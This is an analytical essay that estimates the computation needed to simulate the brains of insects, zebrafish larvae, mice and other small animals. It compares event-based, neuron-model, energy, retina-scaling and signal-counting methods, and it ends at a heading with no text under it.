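The Kenyon cells' share of the honeybee's estimated computation depends heavily on the type of budget. In a time-step budget with one neuron model for every cell, they take at least 40% of the computation for neurons, or 4.8e9 FLOP/s with the Izhikevich model. In an event-based budget, they take almost none. If each has 200 outgoing synapses, as in the fly, and fires once every 40 seconds, all 368,000 together would deliver about 2 million spikes per second to other cells, compared with several billion from the other neurons. This low figure doesn't mean that the Kenyon cells matter little for the bee's learning.

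Vision has the opposite effect. If 41% of a billion synapses are in the optic lobes and carry graded signals, updating them 144 times a second takes 1.2e11 FLOP/s. A bee in flight may need faster vision than a fruit fly. At the housefly's 440 Hz, or 880 updates a second, the estimate rises to 7e11 FLOP/s. Using one weight per connection instead of one per synapse would cut both estimates by a factor of about three, if bees have as many synapses per connection as flies. Even then, the early visual system could need more computation than an Izhikevich model of every neuron in the brain.

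Simulating a honeybee's brain at the same level of detail as the fly's would plausibly take 5e9 to 2e12 FLOP/s. This range is wider than the fly's because the bee's synapse count and the speed of its visual system are both uncertain. There is also no whole-brain simulation of a bee to compare the estimate with.

### Smaller insects

The fruit fly larva's brain has 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses, both counted directly. That is about 180 synapses per neuron, a fifth of the adult's 930, so applying the adult ratio to the larva's neuron count would overstate the larva's event-based budget fivefold.

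The event-based column in the table uses one spike per second and one FLOP per synapse. The estimates for the ant and the solitary bee assume that 90% of brain cells are neurons and that each neuron has 930 synapses. The estimate for the wasp uses the fruit fly larva's 180 synapses per neuron.

| Insect | Neurons in the brain | Event-based | Izhikevich neurons | Hodgkin-Huxley neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
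| Fruit fly larva | 3,016 | 5.5e5 | 3.9e7 | 3.6e9 |
| *Megaphragma* wasp | up to about 10,000 | 1.8e6 | 1.3e8 | 1.2e10 |
| Desert harvester ant | about 80,000 | 7.5e7 | 1.1e9 | 1e11 |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 | 1.3e8 | 1.8e9 | 1.7e11 |
| Honeybee worker | 550,000 to 850,000 | 5e8 to 3e9 | 7e9 to 1.1e10 | 7e11 to 1e12 |
| Solitary bee *Centris pallida*, female | about 1.3 million | 1.2e9 | 1.7e10 | 1.6e12 |

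From the larva to *Centris*, the neuron-based figures grow about 430-fold and the event-based ones about 2,200-fold. The event-based figures grow more because the adult brains also have more synapses per neuron. In the larva, an Izhikevich neuron takes about 70 times as much computation as its synapses, compared with 14 times in the adult fly. The smallest insects are therefore more like the nematode, in that their computation total depends mostly on the choice of neuron model.

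The estimate for the wasp also depends on how its neurons signal. In 2005, Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated that an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres would fire by accident, because a single channel opening at random could start a spike. A very small insect has little room for thicker axons, but its signals travel only a short distance, so it could use graded potentials instead. If all the wasp's synapses were graded and as fast as a fruit fly's photoreceptors, the estimate would be 5e8 FLOP/s, almost 300 times the event-based figure in the table. Nobody has recorded from enough of the wasp's neurons to say which estimate is closer.

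## Worked estimates for zebrafish, mice and other small vertebrates

A week-old zebrafish larva has roughly as many neurons as an adult fruit fly, so simulating the neurons of either takes about the same computation. Simulating the larva's synapses takes less than simulating the fly's, because the larva has fewer of them.

### The zebrafish larva

Zanichelli and colleagues left larval zebrafish out of their computing estimates because they could not find a reliable synapse count. Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues (2025) have since supplied one in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection of the larval zebrafish brain*. Their software detected 29.5 million synapses from axons onto dendrites and 9.5 million from axons onto other axons. The usual figure of 30 million covers only the first group, but an event-based estimate should include both. About 15% of the detections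 are false, which leaves about 33 million synapses. Including any that the software missed would raise this number.

The same map contains 187,053 cell bodies. Petkova and colleagues counted 116,000 neurons, defined as cells that the software had linked to at least one synapse. This is a lower bound, because the software often fails to attach a neuron's branches to its cell body. Janelia Research Campus' *Fish Fire&Wire*, a draft connectome of a six-day-old larva, has about 140,000 neurons. The familiar figure of 100,000 therefore looks too low. With 116,000 to 140,000 neurons, the larva has about 240 to 290 synapses per neuron, less than a third of the adult fly's 930.

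Firing rates are known for only a few cell types. Zanichelli and colleagues list about 9 spikes per second for some sensory neurons and for the simple spikes of Purkinje cells, and about 4 for the neurons that carry signals out of the cerebellum. Some neurons that control balance are almost silent at rest, while motor neurons in embryos fire 40 to 50 times a second during bursts. A reasonable range for the average rate is 0.1 to 10 spikes per second. It may soon be possible to measure the average directly, since one group has imaged the voltage of 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, though so far in only one fish.

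The event-based estimate, at 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, is

low: 3.3e7 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 3.3e6 FLOP/s

high: 3.3e7 synapses × 10 spikes per second × 100 FLOPs = 3.3e10 FLOP/s.

The time-step estimate for the neurons is 1.5e9 to 1.8e9 FLOP/s with the Izhikevich model and 1.4e11 to 1.7e11 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Updating every synapse each millisecond, at one FLOP per update, would add 3.3e10 FLOP/s. A reasonable range for simulating the larva's brain with one compartment per neuron is 1.5e9 to 2e11 FLOP/s, almost the same as the fly's. The larva's range depends less on graded signals than the fly's does, because most neurons in the larva's brain spike and brain counts usually exclude the retina.

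### Forecasting the larva's brain activity

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests programs that predict the larva's brain activity without simulating its neurons. The researchers filmed the calcium signals of 71,721 neurons in one larva for two hours, at one frame every 0.9 seconds. They held the fish's head still, left its tail free and showed it nine kinds of visual scene, some of which moved in response to its attempts to swim. A program receives 4 or 256 frames of activity and must predict the next 32, about half a minute. Its score is the average absolute error over all the neurons.

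Lueckmann and colleagues compared several trained models with two simple rules. One rule predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts its average response to the same point in a repeated stimulus. The trained models mostly beat both rules, but when they received only four frames, just 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus rule at the end of the half minute. With 256 frames, most of the models performed about equally well, including one that predicts each neuron only from its own past activity.

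The simplest trained model multiplies each neuron's past values by one table of weights to predict its next 32 values. With 4 frames of input, this takes 4 × 32 × 2 = 256 FLOPs per neuron for each forecast, or about 6e5 FLOP/s for all 71,721 neurons. With 256 frames, it takes 4e7 FLOP/s. The best model for short inputs works directly on the three-dimensional video, which has 170 million points per frame. If it uses 1,000 FLOPs per point, it needs about 2e11 FLOP/s, mostly to process images.

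None of these figures is a good estimate of what the larva's brain computes. A model that ignores every connection between neurons can do about as well as models that combine information across neurons, so a program does not yet have to reproduce the network's computation to do well on the benchmark. The recordings are also about 100 times too slow to follow the larva's fastest neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that they recorded 70% to 80% of the brain's neurons, but if a larva of this age has 140,000 neurons, they recorded only about half. Neurons are partly random, so some of the forecasting error is unavoidable, but nobody knows how much. Researchers are mapping the wiring of the same fish, which will let them test whether knowing the connections improves the forecasts.

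### Simulated fish circuits

Simulations of the larva's neurons have so far covered single circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation, published by Vishwanathan and colleagues in 2024, of a brainstem circuit that helps the fish hold its eyes in position. It is based on about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses. Each simulated neuron has a firing rate instead of separate spikes, and its input is a weighted sum of other neurons' rates. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies within each group of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish. Updating its synapses 100 times a second, at two FLOPs per synapse per update, takes 1.5e7 FLOP/s. Updating all 33 million synapses in the brain the same way would take 6.6e9 FLOP/s, about four times the Izhikevich figure for the neurons.

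simZFish, built by Liu and colleagues, comes closer to matching behaviour. It has a body of seven segments, two cameras for eyes and simulated water. Its controller uses one unit for each population of similar neurons, with connections inferred from recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish. The simulated fish holds its place in a current by watching the scene below it, as a real larva does, and a robot with the same controller can do this too. Using one unit per population greatly reduces the arithmetic, and for this behaviour the simplification seems to do little harm. But real larvae also hunt, escape, learn and follow one another, so the result does not give a figure for the whole animal.

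### Adult fish, lizards and amphibians

An adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons, roughly 70 to 90 times as many as the larva. No synapse count seems to exist for the whole brain of any adult fish, lizard or amphibian. One way to estimate the number is to multiply the neuron count by the number of synapses per neuron in another animal. For the adult zebrafish, the larva's ratio, rounded to 300, gives 3e9 synapses, and the mouse's ratio of 1,400 gives 1.4e10.

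Brain volume provides a check on the two estimates from ratios. The larva's brain fits in a box of 0.08 cubic millimetres, so its 33 million synapses amount to about 4e8 per cubic millimetre of the box, close to the 5.2e8 measured in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. An adult zebrafish's brain is about 4.5 millimetres long and up to 2 millimetres thick. If it is also 2 millimetres wide, its box is 18 cubic millimetres and would hold about 7e9 synapses at the larva's density, which is between the two estimates.

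Amphibians are harder to estimate because the axolotl count, about 160,000 neurons, covers only the telencephalon. In the guppy, the telencephalon has 15% of the brain's neurons. If the axolotl's share is similar, its whole brain has about 1.1 million neurons. But the share could easily differ by a factor of two or more between a fish and a salamander.

Where nobody has counted synapses, the table assumes 300 to 1,400 per neuron. The number in the synapse column is also the event-based estimate in FLOP/s, assuming each neuron spikes once per second and each spike takes one FLOP at each synapse.

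| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Synapses, or event-based FLOP/s | Izhikevich neurons, FLOP/s | Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva | 116,000 to 140,000 | 3.3e7 | 1.5e9 to 1.8e9 | 1.4e11 to 1.7e11 |
| Axolotl | about 1.1 million, by scaling | 3e8 to 1.5e9 | 1.4e10 | 1.3e12 |
| Mouse-sized lizard | about 3.5 million, by scaling | 1e9 to 5e9 | 4.6e10 | 4.2e12 |
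| Guppy | 4.3 million | 1.3e9 to 6e9 | 5.6e10 | 5.2e12 |
| Adult zebrafish | 10 million | 3e9 to 1.4e10 | 1.3e11 | 1.2e13 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1e11 to 2.3e11 | 9.1e11 | 8.4e13 |
| Asian water monitor (a lizard) | 78 million | 2.3e10 to 1.1e11 | 1e12 | 9.4e13 |

The synapse column is the least reliable for all of these animals except the mouse and the larva. Firing rates in cold-blooded animals add uncertainty because they can change with temperature. If a lizard's neurons speed up with warmth as much as the crab stomach rhythm does, they would fire almost six times as fast at 35 °C as at 15 °C. The lizard's event-based figure would then change by the same factor between a cool morning and an afternoon in the sun, while its time-step figures would stay the same.

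### The mouse

Common inputs for the mouse are 70 million neurons, 1e11 to 1e12 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. Together they give

low: 1e11 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e10 FLOP/s

high: 1e12 × 1 × 100 = 1e14 FLOP/s.

The high-end synapse count is hard to defend, because even if the whole brain (420 to 460 cubic millimetres) were as dense in synapses as the cortex, it would have only about 2.3e11. The high-end firing rate, however, may be too low. Energy calculations for the rodent cortex assume an average of 4 spikes per second, based on recordings in rats. Changing both inputs gives 2.3e11 × 4 × 100 = 9e13 FLOP/s, so the changes nearly cancel and the upper limit stays at about 1e14.

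Simulating the mouse's neurons takes 9.1e11 FLOP/s with the Izhikevich model and 8.4e13 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Updating 1e11 synapses every millisecond would add 1e14 FLOP/s. If the simulation updates synapses only when spikes arrive and models each neuron as one compartment, a reasonable range for the whole brain is 1e12 to 2e14 FLOP/s.

The average number of synapses per neuron differs greatly between regions of the mouse brain. The cubic millimetre of visual cortex has about 120,000 neurons, with an average of 4,400 synapses each. Cerebellar granule cells typically receive only about four excitatory inputs each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cerebellum has about 52 million neurons, more than the 42 million in older counts. A time-step budget that used the same model for every neuron would assign about three quarters of its neuron computation to the cerebellum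 and only about an eighth to the neocortex.

### A mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer

In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The title of the team's paper gives 9 million neurons, or about 2,900 synapses per neuron. No connectome of the whole cortex exists, so the team took cell properties and the connections between regions from Allen Institute databases.

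Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. According to the *Publication* page for Neulite, the simulation software, the team used the "perisomatic" model. In the Allen Institute's version of that model, the channels that produce spikes are at the cell body, and the dendrites conduct voltage passively. The simulation therefore doesn't solve a full set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every compartment. It follows how signals spread and combine along the dendrites, but not the spikes that real dendrites can produce.

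The team needed up to 32 seconds on the full machine to simulate one second of activity. Arkhipov said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The model's synapses do not change with experience, and it lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov also told GeekWire that being able to run a model of this size doesn't make it accurate or complete.

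Smaller models have been compared more closely with real mice. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues built a model of a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. They showed it moving gratings and compared its firing rates and direction preferences with electrode recordings. The model reproduced firing rates well, but a later study found that it did not match the recorded pattern of currents across the layers of the cortex. That study improved the match by adjusting connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

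### Why the supercomputer's speed is not the mouse's FLOP/s

Fugaku can perform 4.4e17 FLOP/s, or 1.4e19 FLOPs in 32 seconds. This might suggest that simulating a mouse cortex in real time takes 1.4e19 FLOP/s, which is more than 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range for the human brain.

The model's equations require far less arithmetic. Suppose each neuron has 200 passive compartments at 10 FLOPs per step, each synapse takes 5 FLOPs per step, and the steps last 0.1 milliseconds. The compartments then take 1.8e14 FLOPs per simulated second and the synapses 1.3e15, for a total of about 1.5e15. These inputs are guesses, but even a total ten times higher would be only about a thousandth of what Fugaku could have done in the time.

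Much of the machine's capacity probably went unused because its processors were waiting for data. Fugaku has 7.6 million processor cores, so each simulated only about one neuron, and the cores had to exchange spikes across nearly 159,000 computers. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, in one detailed study, memory and communication limited every type of brain simulation examined. Both are falling further behind processors, whose peak speed has improved about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips.

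Memory also affects how many chips a simulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron, together with its synapses, takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough to simulate the whole brain, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes of the 1 to 2 terabytes required. A modeller would have to use four to eight chips and leave most of their processing power idle. A memory shortage can also add computation. Carlsmith notes that Izhikevich once lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of a large simulation, so his program generated the wiring again at every step, which added arithmetic unrelated to the brain's activity.

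Arkhipov expects that Fugaku could also hold a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. If so, Fugaku is big enough for two brain models whose neuron counts differ more than 600-fold, so its size indicates very little about what the smaller model needs.

### Where the human-brain assumptions begin to hold

Carlsmith's method for the human brain assumes that neurons have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each and signal mainly with spikes. Neurons in the zebrafish larva also signal mainly with spikes, but they have fewer than 1,000 synapses each. If each synapse receives one spike per second and uses one FLOP per spike, the larva's synapses add about 2% to the computation needed for Izhikevich neurons. In the mouse, which has 1,400 to 3,300 synapses per neuron, they add 11% to 25%, within the human range of 8% to 77%.

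The assumptions therefore hold reasonably well for a brain of about 70 million neurons, and they may hold for one of 10 million. Adult fish and lizards have neuron counts between those of the fish larva and the mouse, and nobody has made the synapse counts needed to tell which they more closely resemble. The number of neurons is only a rough guide, since the adult fly has over three times as many synapses per neuron as a fish larva with a brain of similar size. The low human firing rate is a separate assumption, and if mouse neurons average 4 spikes per second, Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 would underestimate the mouse's synaptic computation by a factor of 4 to 40.

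## Checking a figure against energy use and behaviour

Every estimate so far multiplies a number of neurons or synapses by a rate and a number of FLOPs, so they could all share the same errors. Carlsmith's three other methods start from the energy a brain uses, from artificial systems that already do part of its work, and from the signals that pass between neurons. He applied them to the human brain, but some of the best data on how much energy neurons use to signal comes from flies.

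### A ceiling from energy use

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. That is about 3e-21 joules at room temperature. An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it overwrites a number, so its power supply limits how many operations it can perform. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for a brain:

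bit erasures per second ≤ neural power / (kT ln 2).

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most around 7e21 bit erasures per second. The resting fly brain makes about 5.1e12 molecules of ATP per second. Carlsmith gives the energy in an ATP molecule as 20 kT in a note, and erasing a bit takes at least 0.69 kT, so each molecule can power at most 29 erasures at any temperature. The fly brain can therefore perform at most about 1.5e14 erasures per second.

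Nobody seems to have measured how much power a worm's nervous system uses. An adult *C. elegans* consumes very roughly 10 picomoles of oxygen a minute, enough to make about 5e11 molecules of ATP per second. An animal's brain usually uses 1% to 5% of its resting energy, according to lecture slides by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin. The worm's share could be higher, since almost a third of its body cells are neurons.

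Converting bit erasures into FLOPs requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. A computer that adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only the sum erases about 32 bits, so the table also gives a ceiling on FLOPs for that case.

| Nervous system | ATP per second | Bit erasures per second, at most | FLOP/s at 32 erasures each | Estimate for simulating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 5e9 to 2.5e10 | 1.5e11 to 7e11 | 5e9 to 2e10 | 1e5 to 1e9 |
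| Fruit fly, brain | 5.1e12 | 1.5e14 | 5e12 | 1e9 to 2e11 |

The fly's energy ceiling is at least 23 times the top of the fly's range, so it rules out none of the earlier budgets. The worm's ceiling is slightly more useful because, at 32 erasures per FLOP, it is below the 3.6e10 to 2e11 FLOP/s needed by models that divide every neuron into 100 compartments. If the limit applies, the worm cannot be doing that much irreversible arithmetic, and a program that needs less should be able to match it.

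Larson doubts that the limit applies. He told Open Philanthropy that some of the brain's computation might not erase any bits. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for such steps, so an operation whose inputs can be recovered from its output can in theory use as little energy as one likes. Carlsmith agrees that the method isn't conclusive, but he finds some related arguments persuasive, and several of the experts he consulted were quite confident in them.

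Larson's possibility seems unlikely given the known signalling processes in neurons. Ions flow down their gradients and pumps move them back, which releases heat every time. A more serious difficulty is that a physical process can do with little energy what takes a digital program many operations. Two currents that meet in a wire add together, and so do the currents from two synapses on one dendrite. A program might need many FLOPs to simulate a process that erases only a few bits, in which case the number of erasures would not limit the number of FLOPs.

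Chemistry inside the cell could also work much closer to the Landauer limit than electrical signals do. Carlsmith cites a 2017 calculation by Kempes and colleagues that protein synthesis uses about ten times that minimum. If a worm's behaviour depended on molecular computation of that kind, the ceiling would be a realistic figure.

### What a bit costs in a fly

Measured energy use per bit gives a much lower figure for computation than Landauer's principle does. The standard source is *The metabolic cost of neural information*, in which Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998) recorded from photoreceptors in the intact eye of the blowfly and measured the resistance of the cell membrane by injecting current. BioNumbers' *Number of ATP hydrolysed to transmit a bit at a chemical synapse* lists their result as 10,000 molecules of ATP per bit, or about 290,000 times the Landauer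 minimum.

Some later accounts misstate this figure. *Brain activity and cognition* (2015) equates 10,000 ATP molecules with 5e-14 joules, but at 20 kT per molecule they hold only about 8e-16 joules. Anyone who uses the figure in joules will underestimate, by a factor of about 60, how many bits a brain's energy supply can support.

Niven and colleagues used the same approach to compare photoreceptors in four species. A cell's voltage and resistance determine how much current leaks through its membrane. To hold the cell steady, its pumps must return the same ions, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they push out and two potassium ions they bring in. For a blowfly photoreceptor in bright light, this gives 7e9 ATP molecules per second. Measurements of the retina's oxygen consumption give 6.5e9, so the method seems sound.

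At 955 bits per second, the blowfly cell uses about 7 million ATP molecules per bit. A fruit fly's photoreceptor uses about 100 million ATP molecules per second in the dark and four to five times as many in daylight, when it carries about 200 bits per second. That comes to 2 to 2.5 million molecules per bit in daylight. Both per-bit figures are hundreds of times the ATP used per bit at the synapse because they include the energy needed to keep the whole cell running.

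Dividing the fly brain's 5.1e12 ATP molecules per second by these amounts of ATP per bit gives between 2 million and 500 million bits per second. The higher figure assumes that synapses use all the energy. If a program needs 1 to 100 FLOPs to handle each bit, 500 million bits per second require 5e8 to 5e10 FLOP/s, close to the event-based range of 1.3e8 to 5.2e10. The ranges agree partly because the upper firing rate used in the event-based range came from the same ATP figure.

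For the worm, the comparison between fly species is more useful than any single energy figure. Niven and colleagues found that a photoreceptor's total energy use rises roughly as its top information rate to the power of 1.7. A worm neuron can use about 1.7e7 to 8e7 ATP molecules per second if the animal's neural energy is spread evenly over its 302 neurons. If it followed the same curve as the fly photoreceptors, it could carry about 30 to 75 bits per second. At the 2.8 bits per sample measured in houseflies, that is 11 to 27 samples per second, enough to represent signals up to 5 to 13 Hz.

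This estimate falls between the low and high cases for the worm's bandwidth (3 and 70 Hz), nearer the low one. With simple neuron equations, it gives a budget of 2e5 to 5e5 FLOP/s for the whole worm. But the curve is based on four species of fly, and the worm lies well below the slowest of them. A noisier worm synapse would carry fewer bits per sample, so it would need a higher bandwidth and more updates to carry the same number of bits.

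Energy use is also an inconsistent measure of how much a cell is doing. A photoreceptor in the dark still uses a fifth to a quarter as much energy as it does in daylight. As the light brightens, the energy used per bit falls about threefold in the fruit fly and tenfold in the larger flies. Two brains that use energy at the same rate could therefore carry very different amounts of information, depending on how much of that energy only keeps cells ready to signal.

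### Moravec's scale

The functional method takes a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, counts the operations the computer needs, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used the human retina. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image around ten times a second. In his experience, a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so

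1e6 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1e9 instructions per second.

Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000, his figure for how much larger the brain is, to get 1e14 instructions per second for a person. An instruction is one step of a computer program. Many steps only move data, so an instruction is usually worth no more than one FLOP.

Unlike most of the sources above, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rates animals by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour, and puts insects at 1 million instructions per second. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, puts insects at about 10 million, a guppy at 1 billion, a lizard at 5 billion and a mouse at 100 billion. He calls the extrapolation from the retina "risky".

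The scale has some inconsistencies. He assigns 50 billion instructions per second to a gram of rat brain, but 100 billion to a mouse, whose brain weighs less than half a gram. His figures for vertebrates are still close to a budget of one FLOP per synapse per second. That budget gives 1.3e9 to 6e9 for the guppy, 1e9 to 5e9 for the lizard and 1e11 to 2.3e11 for the mouse. For the fruit fly, it gives 1.3e8, which is 13 to 130 times his figure for insects.

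Moravec's figures for insects are low because he scales by brain volume. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) explains that he switched from counting neurons to measuring volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Insect neurons are tiny, and a fly has about 20 times as many per cubic millimetre as a mouse. Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume even for people, because the retina and the brain differ in structure. He preferred neuron counts.

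Moravec's own reasoning also suggests that insects need more computation per neuron than his scale gives them. He allows 1,000 instructions per second for each human neuron because he thinks an efficient program would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons instead of single cells. He describes insect neurons as hardwired, each with its own function, so a program would have fewer large groups to imitate. Yet he allows an insect with 100,000 neurons only 10 to 100 instructions per second for each neuron.

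The choice of retina model matters even more than the choice between volume and neurons. Carlsmith compares Moravec's figure with two artificial networks trained to predict the spikes of retinal cells. One takes about 2.2e10 FLOP/s to predict 2,500 cells, or about 1e7 per cell. The other takes about 1e8 for one cell. At these rates, a million output cells would take 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 and 100,000 times as much as Moravec's programs. The table scales both kinds of figure to small animals, using 100 million neurons for the human retina.

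| Animal | Moravec's retina figure, by volume | Moravec's retina figure, by neurons | Retina networks, by neurons | Estimate for simulating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | not known | 3e3 | 3e7 to 3e8 | 1e5 to 1e9 |
| Fruit fly | 3e6 | 1.4e6 | 1.4e10 to 1.4e11 | 1e9 to 2e11 |
| Honeybee | 7e7 | 6e6 to 9e6 | 6e10 to 9e11 | 5e9 to 2e12 |
| Mouse | 3e10 | 7e8 | 7e12 to 7e13 | 1e12 to 2e14 |

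For every animal, the estimates from the retina networks fall within the simulation range, while those from Moravec's programs fall below it by a factor of 30 or more. The networks have to reproduce the spikes of particular cells, whereas Moravec's programs only had to detect edges and movement. His programs also left out other functions of the retina, such as adapting to changes in light and anticipating motion. Carlsmith would be surprised if these other functions accounted for four or five orders of magnitude, and he suspects that the networks are larger than necessary.

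Any estimate based on the retina depends on the assumption that the rest of the nervous system resembles it. Larson thinks it safer to assume that other regions are more complex, because they have different cells and circuits. The retina also learns less than most of the brain, and signals run through it mostly in one direction. Other regions are hard to base an estimate on because they have several functions at once. In the mouse's primary visual cortex, for example, the same neurons respond both to what the animal sees and to how it is moving.

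### Robots as a test

Moravec checked his scale against what robots could do. In the early 1990s, robots with 10 million instructions per second could map corridors in two dimensions and navigate them, which he compared to a middling insect or the tiniest fish. Commercial robots with the same power followed a few hand-picked landmarks and lost their way if somebody moved one. With 1 billion instructions per second, his laboratory's program could build a detailed three-dimensional map of a room, processing a little over one camera glimpse per second.

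Moravec's comparisons of robots with insects are impressions, since he did not run both through the same course. His robots also did not have to fly, feed, mate or escape. He notes that insects take lethal risks all the time, whereas customers rejected robots that failed after a month.

Flight no longer needs a large computer either. In 2024 Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues flew a small drone with a spiking network running on Intel's Loihi chip. The network had 28,800 neurons, took its input from a camera that records only changes in brightness, and ran 200 times a second. At ten operations per neuron update, the neurons need about 6e7 operations per second, not counting the connections. The drone could hover, land and move sideways while turning. A fruit fly can do all of this and much more.

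### Bees against an image classifier

Cotra supported her use of brain-sized figures partly by claiming that computer vision models are about as capable as bees and use a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested this claim on a single task in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, published under the name guicost.

The bee data come from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture, then chose among four pictures on a far wall, one of which led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. Over three days and about 80 rewarded visits, the bees learned to pick the picture identical to the sample. When the experimenters then offered new pictures, the bees chose the one from the same category as the sample about 60% of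 the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

guicost estimated that each picture looked to the bee like an image of only 20 by 20 pixels. She therefore chose a classifier built for images of 32 by 32 pixels, which Lee and colleagues described in 2019. It learns each new category from a single example and picks the right one of five 72.8% of the time. By her conversion, the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices. Of the models on the list she used, this one came closest to the bees.

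The classifier takes about 2e7 FLOPs per image. For the bee, guicost borrowed Carlsmith's human values for firing rates and FLOPs and applied them to a million neurons and a billion synapses. This gave 1.3e10 FLOP/s for the whole brain. She assigned a third of it to the mushroom bodies and assumed that a choice takes five seconds:

4e9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2e10 FLOPs per choice.

On these figures, the bee uses 1,000 times as much computation as the classifier. guicost considers the gap small compared with the uncertainties and sees the result as mild support for Cotra's approach. She also thinks it suggests that transformative AI might need less computation than a human brain.

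The main objection, which guicost accepts, is that the classifier does nothing but classify images. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, added that bees also use their eyes to judge movement and distance, that they can probably handle a wider variety of images, and that a bee may know the right answer and fly elsewhere anyway. He guessed that a fair comparison would lower the factor of 1,000 to about 20. Bees also learned the task far less directly, because nobody had trained them to sort pictures by category, which was the sole purpose of the classifier's training.

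Another commenter pointed out that most of a model's computation goes into training, which the comparison leaves out. guicost also counts only the image to be classified. A program that processed all five pictures a bee sees would need about 1e8 FLOPs, which alone reduces the gap to a factor of 200.

The estimate for the bee is weaker still. The five seconds per choice is a guess, and in an event-based budget the Kenyon cells of the mushroom bodies deliver only about 2 million spikes per second. Over five seconds that is 1e7 FLOPs, half of what the classifier uses. But the bee also needs its optic lobes to see the pictures. Updating their synapses at a fruit fly's speed takes 1.2e11 FLOP/s, or 6e11 FLOPs per choice, 30,000 times the classifier's figure. The experiment therefore can't show whether bees or classifiers are more efficient.

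This task can be done with little computation. The classifier needs 4e6 FLOP/s to process one image every five seconds, which is within Moravec's range for insects and about a thousandth of the lowest estimate for simulating a bee.

### Counting signals

The communication method compares how fast signals move through a brain with how fast they move through a computer. Carlsmith mentions it mainly to encourage further work. Larson is interested in a version that uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. In a brain, a link would be a connection or a synapse, and each arriving spike would count as following that link once.

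If a fly's neurons fire 1 to 4 times per second, its 130 million synapses carry 1.3e8 to 5e8 signals per second. Counting its 15 million connections between neurons instead gives 1.5e7 to 6e7. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the fly, 12 Loihi 2 chips delivered about 1e8 spikes per second at high firing rates, which is enough for the connections but not for every individual synapse. A mouse's 1e11 synapses carry 1e10 to 4e11 signals per second if its neurons fire 0.1 to 4 times per second. The supercomputer Fugaku has reached more than 1e14 traversed edges per second, at least 250 times the mouse's figure.

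The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran up to 32 times slower than real time. TEPS (traversed edges per second) measures how many links a computer can follow in total, but a brain simulation also has to deliver every spike to its destination before the next step begins. Simulating the mouse model's dendrites also added work that TEPS doesn't measure. A high TEPS score is therefore necessary for running a large brain model quickly, but not sufficient.

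TEPS also gives every signal equal weight. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* (2012) compares the same motion-sensitive neuron, H1, in blowflies and flesh flies. The blowfly neuron fired about 45% more often but carried only 20% more information, or about a sixth less per spike. Graded neurons have no spikes to count, so a worm's score would depend on the update rate the modeller picks.

The physical limit on how much information one spike could carry is far above what experiments find. *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* (2020) calculates a maximum of about 4.9e11 bits for a spike that uses 1e10 molecules of ATP, while experiments usually find a few bits at most.

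Counting the information that enters the brain avoids both problems. A fruit fly has about 8,700 photoreceptors of the kind Niven and colleagues measured. At 200 bits per second each, they send 1.7 million bits per second into the brain, which is less than an ordinary video stream carries. The true figure is lower because six photoreceptors receive light from each point in the scene, so much of their information is the same. A program would therefore need little data to see what a fly sees, but the number of operations it would perform on each bit is still unknown.

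### What agreement and disagreement show

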